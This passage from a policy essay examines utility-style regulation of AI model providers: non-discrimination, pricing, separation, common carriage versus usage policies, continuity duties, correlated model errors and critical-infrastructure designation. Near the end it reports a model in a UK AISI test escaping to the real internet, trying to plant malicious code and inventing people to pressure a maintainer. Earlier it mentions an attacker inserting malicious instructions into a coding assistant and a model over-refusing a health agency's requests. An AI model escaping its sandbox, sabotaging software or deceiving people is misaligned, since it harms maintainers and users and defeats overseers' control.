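where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the two accounts, and 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. If the model normally solves 80% of the tasks, about 290 runs will reveal a drop to 70%. Revealing a drop to 78% takes about 6,500. A regulator could afford that, provided the developer did not recognise the test account and treat it well. But a measured gap would not prove bad intent, since identical weights already perform differently from one host to another.

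The rule fails more seriously when the developer gains its advantage before it sells anything. The developer can train a model on the tools that its own coding agent uses, so that the model works best with that agent. Rivals are then at a disadvantage even though every customer gets the same model at the same price and speed.

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft also needs tighter wording. It has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that the rules might apply to a two-person company selling a spam filter. Read literally, its ban on bundling model access with other products could prohibit an ordinary chatbot subscription.

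No legislature in the United States or Europe seems close to adopting such a rule. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms to favour their own products, but *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services. For the United States, Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute to a Federal Trade Commission regulation, which would certainly be challenged in court, or to voluntary commitments, which companies have little reason to make.

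### Price regulation

Regulators have traditionally set electricity and telephone prices from a company's costs:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital not yet written off)

They then divide this revenue among the expected sales. To apply the formula to a model, a regulator would have to treat training as a capital investment and decide how long the model will last. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the developer retires the model after sixteen months, which is typical. Depreciation is about $62 million a month, while a 10% annual return on the average remaining capital adds only about $4 million. If the regulator assumes a life of three years instead, depreciation falls to $28 million a month. The price would therefore depend mostly on a guess about how soon the model will be obsolete. A pricing case that began at the model's release and took a year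 would finish only about four months before the model was retired.

The regulator would also have to decide how much of the training cost to assign to outside customers, how much to the developer's own chatbot, and how much to the next model. Even the running costs are hard to verify. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) points out that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Grogan believes the cloud companies overcharge. This is more an inference than a measurement, but a regulator that passed such costs on to customers would have to investigate it.

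A more modest price rule looks workable. Telephone regulators sometimes used an "imputation test", which required a company to price its own retail service as if it had paid the wholesale rate it charged competitors. Suppose a developer sells its coding agent for $100 a month to subscribers who use $300 worth of model access at the public price. A rival that buys the same access can't match the offer without losing money. An imputation test would expose this without anyone having to decide what a model should cost, though the developer might respond by raising the price of its own agent.

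### Separating models from applications

Structural separation removes the conflict of interest altogether. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, and in 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks from investment banks. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* proposes that Congress consider a "Glass-Steagall for AI", among other reforms, after a financial crash in the industry. In a strict version, Anthropic would have to sell Claude Code, OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT, and Google could not put its own model into its search engine.

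A competition authority could check compliance by looking at ownership and contracts, which is much easier than measuring millions of requests. The developer would also have no reason to train its model around its own agent. The industry has been moving the other way. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May 2026 that if SpaceX, which sells the Grok models, bought the coding company Cursor, each would have an incentive to favour the other. SpaceX then bought Cursor, and DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026) that it had renamed the tool by early December.

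It is difficult to draw a line between a model and the products built on it. A developer that sells access to a model trained to edit files and run commands is already selling much of a coding agent. Developers also learn from running their own products how their models fail, and they use the income to pay for training. Separation would not prevent a developer from signing a favourable contract with one of the independent companies, so the non-discrimination rule would still be necessary.

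### Interoperability and portability

Telephone regulators made companies connect calls to their competitors' networks, and later let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. For models, the equivalent would be a common format for requests and a right to export stored conversations, usage logs and fine-tuning data. An inspector could test these requirements by moving a working product to another supplier and recording what breaks.

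Much of this already exists, and changing the connection is easy. But some of Windsurf's customers left rather than use a different model, so for them the models were not interchangeable. Windsurf's fine-tuning is a further problem because it modified Claude, and the modifications are useless without Claude. A company can take its training examples elsewhere and start again, but a right to take the finished model would amount to a right to take Anthropic's weights.

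### Licensing

In many utility industries, a company needed a licence to open for business, and the regulator attached conditions to it. A legislature could require a licence to sell model access above a certain volume, and make equal treatment or reliable service a condition. Compliance would be easy to monitor, since the agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke the terms.

Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes, admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978. An AI licensing agency might well keep out small developers while failing to keep out foreign open-weight models. Licensing is therefore a poor way to ensure fair access, though the argument for licensing dangerous models is a separate one.

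### Public options

A government can also supply the service itself, as it does with the post. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024) uses "public AI" to mean both publicly owned parts of the industry, such as computing facilities and models, and utility-style regulation of the privately owned parts. In a survey summarised by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Karun Parek found government-led programmes in nine countries and sorted them into four approaches.

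Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a public option would add competition, guarantee a basic level of open access and set an "effective price floor". For customers, the government's price would work more like a ceiling, because a private company could not charge much more for a similar service. They also suggest user-owned cooperatives. A group of coding startups could jointly run a model without fearing that their supplier might become their competitor.

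Good open-weight models make both ideas cheaper than they were in 2024, since neither a government nor a cooperative has to train its own model. Either could host an existing one and publish its price, speed and test results, which would also show the public how well the service was doing. Keeping the service up to date would be harder, since newer models can overtake a leading one within months and governments seldom buy anything that quickly. A public option would therefore be more useful as a fallback for a company in Windsurf's position than as a replacement for the best closed models.

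Someone would also have to decide what people may use the public model for. Private developers make that decision now, and fair-access rules could take it away from them.

### Common carriage against usage policies

A common carrier must serve all lawful customers on equal terms, but developers deliberately refuse some lawful requests. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic does this. The company trains Claude to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

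These measures sometimes hit the wrong people. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to arrange access that suited the agency's mission. The remedy for an over-cautious refusal, in other words, was to treat one customer differently from the rest. A non-discrimination rule can allow that where the customer's position really is different. Full common carriage is much less forgiving:

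| Developer's decision | Under non-discrimination | Under common carriage |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a coding startup because a rival may buy it | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| Answers a health agency's questions about pathogens but not the public's | Lawful if the difference is justified | Unlawful to refuse the public's lawful questions |
| Forbids every customer to use the model in autonomous weapons | Lawful | Unlawful where the weapons are lawful |
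| Blocks an account that runs scams | Lawful | Lawful |

The case in the third row became a real dispute in 2026. The US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

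The Department held that a supplier should have no say in the matter. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the disputed uses, and WFMD quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

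Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 26 February in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist, and that to the company's knowledge the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of its models. Anthropic had told the Department that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In March, Anthropic added that operational decisions belong to the military, and that the company's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

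Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military used Claude, but hardly at all about what those uses should be. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security, or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, an emergency statute, which would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label. The President told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days.

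Two courts have since ruled on the label, under different statutes. In August the California district court set one designation aside, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter under the statute. Anthropic said it had no back door into the Department's systems, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour with every new version and that the Department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

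On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither court held that a developer must serve every lawful use, but some commentators come close to that position. Grogan argues that once military contractors have built their systems on a model, a change in its developer's policy disrupts all of them, and that the state alone should decide which lawful uses to pursue. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects when a "mission-critical" vendor takes the business but keeps control over lawful uses. The Takshashila Institution's *The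 Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) sees some irony in this dispute because Anthropic had helped persuade people that advanced AI was too powerful to go uncontrolled.

The appeals court's point about new versions strengthens this argument, because a buyer of a closed model, unlike a buyer of rifles, depends to some extent on the manufacturer's future opinions. But there are several good replies. Anthropic's two limits did not surprise the Department, since they were in force when it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department could also buy from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat. Grogan's solution, which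 requires no compulsion, is for the government to run open-weight models that no vendor can withdraw.

The history of common carriage also helps Anthropic's case a little. A railway could refuse cargo that it could not carry safely, such as explosives. This supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which the company justified mainly by saying that Claude was not reliable enough. It gives less support to the limit on surveillance, which rested partly on the company's view of what a democracy should permit. A railway's safety rules also had to satisfy a court or regulator, while Anthropic answers to nobody outside the company for its usage policy.

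Customers' dependence on a supplier seems to justify requiring it to give them notice and time to leave more than requiring it to supply every use. A legislature could let developers restrict uses as long as they publish the restrictions, apply them to all comparable customers and do not change them suddenly. A regulator could hear complaints that a restriction is unreasonable. The Department would still object, since it wanted no restrictions. But full common carriage would affect much more than two contract terms. Where Claude's training makes it refuse a lawful request, Anthropic would have to train a different model rather than just supply the one it has.

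### Capture, innovation and state control

Critics of utility regulation often say that regulated companies end up controlling their regulators. Sitaraman acknowledges that some people see the whole field as a product of this "regulatory capture", but replies that its rules were often meant to help businesses, for instance by giving a railway's customers fair rates. This explains why some companies welcome regulation, but not how to stop an agency from serving the largest of them. That risk is high for licensing and detailed price-setting, where an agency relies on the companies for information, and lower for a non-discrimination rule that state attorneys general and injured customers can enforce in court, an option that Ramzanali and Rajan leave open.

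Adam Thierer makes the objection about innovation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who part-own AI companies would inevitably start choosing which firms and technologies to support. He opposes nationalisation and government shareholdings, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, but accepts "generally applicable regulations". His argument therefore applies much more to public options than to equal-treatment rules.

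Narechania and Sitaraman argue that fair access encourages innovation, because more companies can build on a model when its developer cannot shut them out. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a startup programme, built their businesses around AI from the start, and that nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They present this as a warning about dependence, but it also shows that founders are willing to build on these models without a neutrality rule. The figures don't show how many of these companies will survive once a supplier decides to compete with them.

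State control is the most serious of the three objections, and the events of 2026 have strengthened it. The California court concluded that officials had used a national security power to make an example of a critic. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* reports that in June the government issued export-control directives that in practice led Anthropic to take two new models offline days after their release. A duty to serve binds only the developer, so it does not protect a startup when the government interrupts the supply.

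Supporters of utility law can reply that the government already has these powers, and that published rules, hearings and appeals would restrain officials as well as companies. Whether they would restrain officials depends on how legislators write the rules. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would excuse developers from serving anyone the federal government has listed as a national security risk. Officials who wanted to harm a startup could put it on such a list, and every developer would then be free to drop it. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring notice, evidence and a hearing before a listing takes effect. The California court held that Anthropic should have had that kind of process in advance, while the appeals court thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

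## What continuity and security rules for models would require

Fair access does little for customers if the model stops working or starts giving bad answers, and either failure in a popular model can affect thousands of products at once. Governments have faced this problem with electricity grids and payment systems, and they usually require operators to keep the service running and keep attackers out.

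### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a hundred symptom-advice services each have a 2% chance of failing on any given day. If each has its own model and they fail for unrelated reasons, an average of two will fail per day, and seldom more than five. If all hundred use the same model, the average is still two, but few or none fail on most days and nearly all fail on an occasional day.

The correlation r measures how far the services fail together. It is 0 when their failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail at the same time. For n services with a failure rate of p, where every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the number of failures is

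np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance for n unrelated services. The bracket grows with n because each service can fail together with n − 1 others. For the hundred services, this gives:

| Correlation r | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.0 |

A correlation of about 0.5 would arise, for example, if an outage of the shared model caused every service to fail on one day in a hundred, and each service had a 1% chance of failing independently on other days. Patients would then lose all hundred services three or four times a year. If failures were unrelated, the chance of losing even twenty on the same day would be about one in a hundred trillion.

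A regulator who looked only at the average number of failures would see no difference between r = 0 and r = 0.5. Whether the difference matters depends on how harm grows with the number of services that fail together. When two services fail, their users can try another or ring a nurse, but when a hundred fail, the helplines are overloaded. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about seventeen times higher at r = 0.5 than at r = 0. For companion apps, however, a hundred going offline together probably does little more harm than the same apps going offline on different days.

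Sharing can also make each service more reliable, since a large developer may run its computers better than a small company would. If the shared model halved the failure rate to 1%, the average would fall to one failure a day, but with a correlation of 0.5 the standard deviation would still be about seven.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

The services can also fail together while online by all giving the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an outage. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled this formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

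Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that the more components decision-makers share, the more often the same people will get the same results from all of them. In their tests, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how each user adapted it. So three products built on one model won't necessarily fail together, and a deployer's choices can make their failures less correlated.

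In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of whether different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. Because any two models agree when both are right, the researchers compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

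Models from the same company agreed more, but the effect was small. After allowing for accuracy, it was about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and about seven on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A deployer that adds a second supplier as a check on the first may therefore get less independence than it expects.

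*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen the answers in training. The measure also creates part of the correlation, because it subtracts the same actual outcome from each model's forecast. Even two people guessing at random would have correlated errors on this measure.

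*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some questions are hard, even independent models will tend to fail them together. The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make at least one more tempting than the others. The true excess agreement is probably smaller than Kim and colleagues' figures suggest. But a health regulator would still have to deal with a hundred services making the same mistake, whatever the reason.

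Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rank real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

This does not justify forcing employers to use different models. When Kim and colleagues let employers compete to fill a fixed number of jobs, applicants as a group got jobs they liked better when employers all used the same model, because those who received offers had more to choose from. Employers did best with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the fact that they had more errors in common than a random selection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree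 about individuals. For those tasks, a regulator could ask for variety with little loss of accuracy, but somebody would have to check task by task whether such models exist.

### What has taken models offline

ChatGPT was partly unavailable for much of 10 June 2025 because a routine update had cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut users off from both ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have lost both at once.

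*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Physical attack is now a risk too. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres that can run AI. Governments can also interrupt a service, as the United States did with its export directives of June 2026.

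Nobody has published how many dependent products each of these events stopped, or for how long. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore an illustration, and a regulator would have to require companies to report these data before it could estimate the real figure.

### Five duties

Customers need notice when a developer changes or retires a model. A rule could require the developer to keep the old version running for a fixed period, long enough for a hospital supplier to repeat its safety tests. The duty should also cover changes in how a company hosts a model, because these can also change the model's answers. An exception for emergencies seems unavoidable, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw should fix it the same day and explain afterwards.

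Notice works better with staged release, which takes little effort and limits how many services a single mistake can reach. If the developer moves ten of the hundred symptom services to the new version and waits a week, a bad update harms only those ten, and the operators of the other ninety can learn from it before they switch.

A fallback supplier is the obvious protection against outages. Suppose two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If their outages have a correlation of only 0.1, both will be down for more than nine hours. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the suppliers share a cloud company, a network provider or a power station, which a deployer can rarely find out by itself.

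If half the market names the same company as its backup, that company might not have enough capacity to handle the extra requests when its rival fails. The American Security Project reports that a fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including the power, cooling and chips, and that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Someone would have to pay for chips that sit idle most of the year. For important services, an open-weight model on the deployer's own machines may be a better backup, even if it is less capable. A symptom service could also fall back on a telephone line staffed by a nurse.

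Incident reporting would let a regulator detect patterns that no single company can see. One deployer notices that its own product has gone wrong, while an agency that receives forty such reports in one morning can infer that the model is responsible. Defining an incident is hard, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later there is still no settled definition of what a company must report. Downtime is easy to define, but a definition based on it would miss a symptom service that stays online and starts to reassure people with chest pain.

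Deployers as well as developers would have to report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents from the day their training passes a compute threshold. That would cover the company that can repair the model, but the deployer or its customers will often see the harm first.

In a stress test, a regulator asks companies to rehearse a failure. A hospital group might switch its main model off for a day and record what stops. A second exercise would leave the model on but feed staff wrong answers, to see whether anyone objects. Banks and hospitals could run both without the developer's help. Regulators would then need to compare the results across companies, which existing audits don't do. Kim and colleagues note that a New York City law makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, and that the effects of many firms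 sharing one algorithm remain largely unexplored. They add that leaderboards could track correlated errors with data they already collect.

Protecting a model's weights from theft serves a different purpose from continuity rules, because copying the weights does not interrupt anyone's service. The main reason to prevent theft is to stop the thief from misusing the model. Tampering threatens continuity more. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attacker had changed the software around the model, not its weights, so a security rule limited to weights would not have covered the attack. Keeping the weights secret is pointless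 for open-weight models, but users still need a way to check that they have downloaded a genuine copy.

### The precedent in finance

European and British regulators already impose several of these duties on technology companies that serve banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's rules on "critical third parties" have both applied since January 2025. Both address the concern that many banks depend on the same few suppliers, which no bank can supervise alone.

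| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the suppliers | The three EU financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| The test | The effect of a large failure, how far important firms rely on the supplier, and how hard it is to replace | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it |
| What the supplier must do | Provide information, accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Follow binding rules on testing, incidents, changes and the ending of services |
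| If the supplier resists | Daily penalties for obstruction; as a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using it | Regulators can give it orders, criticise it publicly or restrict its sales to financial firms |

The EU puts more of the burden on the customer. Banks must keep a register of their technology suppliers, report major incidents and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. The supplier may decline a regulator's recommendation if it explains why. British regulators can write rules that bind suppliers directly. Those rules come closer to the five duties because they cover changes to a service as well as its collapse.

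The EU has done more with its powers than the UK. Its first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops language models. The UK had not named any companies by January 2026, when a House of Commons committee complained about the delay.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. EU supervisors can inspect Amazon's arrangements for keeping the service running, but Amazon's place on the list does not by itself make Anthropic answer to them for a new version that misjudges loan applications. The criteria seem broad enough for supervisors to add model developers to the list. Open-weight models are a harder case because there may be no supplier. Twenty banks could run the same downloaded weights on their own machines and refuse the same customers, and supervisors would have no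 contract to examine.

### Whether to designate AI in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law for model developers. The debate there is about whether the President should add AI to the country's sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy and water. *The Invisible Backbone*, which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the fullest case for adding it in August 2026.

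A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The companion app does not meet this definition, even if many people love it. A model that the armed forces use to choose targets might meet it, depending on what they could use instead if they lost the model.

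The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has proposed four criteria for recognising a new sector:

1. Its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would be debilitating.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

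On the first criterion, Kelly and Maksimov define the sector very broadly. It includes models and their weights, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, the platforms that deliver models to customers, and even fibre and power equipment built for AI data centres. A chip factory and a chatbot platform contribute to the same product, but they have different weaknesses and owners. The breadth helps the sector meet the second criterion, since losing all of this at once would be debilitating, but it makes the sector less coherent.

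Their evidence on disruption consists mostly of adoption figures. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use does not show that losing a model would be disruptive, since an official who drafts letters with a model can also draft them without one. The American Security Project offers stronger evidence, citing more than 440 government uses in which an AI system's output is the main basis for a significant decision. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is also a rough test. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it presumably thought it could eventually manage without that model, though perhaps not immediately. For language models in general, the second criterion is plausible but unproven.

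Kelly and Maksimov are most persuasive on the third criterion. They compare AI with space systems and the bioeconomy, which CISA considered under the same framework and President Biden left off the list in 2024. Space already had regulators, and officials thought the bioeconomy's risks too similar to those of other sectors. They argue that AI has no regulator equal to its risks, some of which are peculiar to it, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. But officials also rejected space because it was already part of "many different sectors". The same is true of AI, and Maksimov told CyberScoop that AI will be prevalent in finance, energy and government services. Kelly and Maksimov treat this spread across sectors as a reason to designate AI, so they need a better answer to the officials' objection.

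The benefit of coordination, the fourth criterion, depends on how well the coordinating body works. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council where companies could discuss threats privately with officials. The oil and gas industry then stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group, according to the think tank FDD (2026). A replacement called ANCHOR-CI began in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that CISA runs it and appoints its members, and that some of its meetings are exempt from public transparency laws. Former officials told Axios, in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), that CISA lacked the staff to contribute properly to planning on AI. A developer might therefore gain less from designation in 2026 than the framework assumes.

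### What designation would compel

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give the sector a lead agency and a place in the national risk plan, and entitle it to intelligence about threats. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists free help that comes with designation, including incident response and security software. Kelly and Maksimov expect designation to bring developers under the 2022 incident reporting law once officials decide what counts as an incident.

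Designating models as critical infrastructure would not alone require a developer to give notice of a new version, keep an old one running or arrange a spare supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system of voluntary partnerships between government and business. The American Security Project says that lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements, but how much they can enforce depends on the powers Congress has given each one. Kelly and Maksimov seem to accept this, because they separately ask Congress to let the executive set security baselines for AI. Congress would have to pass a law to impose most of the five duties.

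Designation could also increase the government's influence over developers. Kelly and Maksimov want the lead agency to coordinate powers such as the Defense Production Act, mainly to secure supply chains and speed up construction. Hegseth threatened to use the same act to compel Anthropic to provide its services. Designation would not create that power, but officials using it could cite the designation as a formal finding that the model is vital.

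Some critics object to classifying AI itself as critical infrastructure. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as something that critical infrastructure makes possible. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, naming data centres and communications, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. His agency is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular assets whose loss would do most damage. The American Security Project's proposal fits this view better, because its seventeenth sector would cover only AI data centres. That would address power cuts and drones but not a bad update, which can reach every customer even when every data centre is working.

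The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written as Congress took up the subject in early 2024, argues that current policy lets officials classify nearly anything as critical infrastructure, and that a system with such vague boundaries is unfit for regulating AI. The breadth of Kelly and Maksimov's sector gives this argument some support.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects departments to fight over which would lead. Kelly and Maksimov want CISA to lead, but Commerce and the Treasury have had more influence on AI policy under President Trump. Hayden also told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so a developer could receive many of the benefits without a new sector. He still expects frontier models to come under some critical infrastructure sector eventually. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's risk centre, expects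 the same for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, though he warns that the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

AI was still not a critical infrastructure sector when Kelly and Maksimov published their proposal, and the President does not appear to have made it one since. The White House has put its effort into a new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force. Two weeks later, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reported that the agency had picked about a hundred vital companies for talks on strengthening their systems. In late November, the White House announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to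 Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). For now, an American hospital that wants notice before its model changes has to negotiate a contract that requires it.

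## Whether a language model is an agent

Rules on continuity and security deal with a model that stops, changes or is obtained by unauthorized people. They help little when the model is running normally and a system built on it does something nobody asked for. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to solve a puzzle on a simulated computer network. The model went onto the real internet, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

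"Agent" is a natural word for a system that does this, but it has several meanings, which would lead a legislator to different rules.

### Four senses of agency

- Goal-directed behaviour: a system chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcome, and tries another route when one closes. An observer can test for this from outside by blocking a route.
- Having beliefs and aims of its own: the beliefs respond to evidence, and at least some of the aims outlast whatever task somebody assigned.
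- Acting for a principal in law: one party authorises another to act on its behalf, and what the other does within that authority binds the first. A purchasing manager who signs an order binds the company.
- Bearing responsibility: others can call the entity to account, and it has to explain itself, pay or take a punishment.

An entity can be an agent in one of these senses and not in another.

| | Goal-directed | Own beliefs and aims | Can act for a principal in law | Responsible |
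|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No |
| Guide dog | Yes | Probably | No | No, people answer for it |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful | No, people and companies answer for it |

Most of what a safety regulator does depends only on goal-directed behaviour. Someone who puts up a fence for a dog needs to know that the dog will look for gaps, but doesn't need to know whether it has beliefs. Similarly, a company deciding which passwords to give a coding agent needs to know what the system will try when its first attempt fails.

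Legal agency is a separate question about whose act something was. Somebody has to be responsible, but a court can often decide who without treating the software as a party, as a tribunal did when it held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had said.

Whether a language model has beliefs and aims matters mainly for predicting its behavior. A system with a lasting aim of its own might pursue it in every product and hide it from inspectors. If a system only pursues the tasks it is assigned, the danger arises mostly when harmful means would accomplish the task. A regulator would test these two systems differently, so the question is worth asking even though most rules do not depend on the answer.

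### The cultural-technology argument

The best-known case against calling language models agents appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, combine political science, psychology, statistics and sociology. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. People have long depended on cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, to learn from one another. They also depend on social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which condense what millions of people know or want into a price, a statistic or a result.
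2. A large model combines features of both. It summarises an enormous body of human text, and it lets people rearrange that text in ways no library catalogue could.
3. Intelligent agents have other capacities. They perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals.
4. Large models lack these capacities. They sample text and have no conception of truth, which is why they keep inventing facts, and making them bigger will not change this.
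5. People see agents in them anyway, because people have always turned large impersonal systems into characters.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models belong in the same category as print and markets. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts. The questions worth asking are therefore the ones people asked about earlier technologies: who gains, who loses, and whether culture becomes more uniform. Print eventually got editors and libel law, and banking got deposit insurance. Language models will also need their own institutions, but nobody will build them while the debate is about superintelligent machines.

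Farrell and colleagues think large models might help to transform whole societies, as print and markets did.

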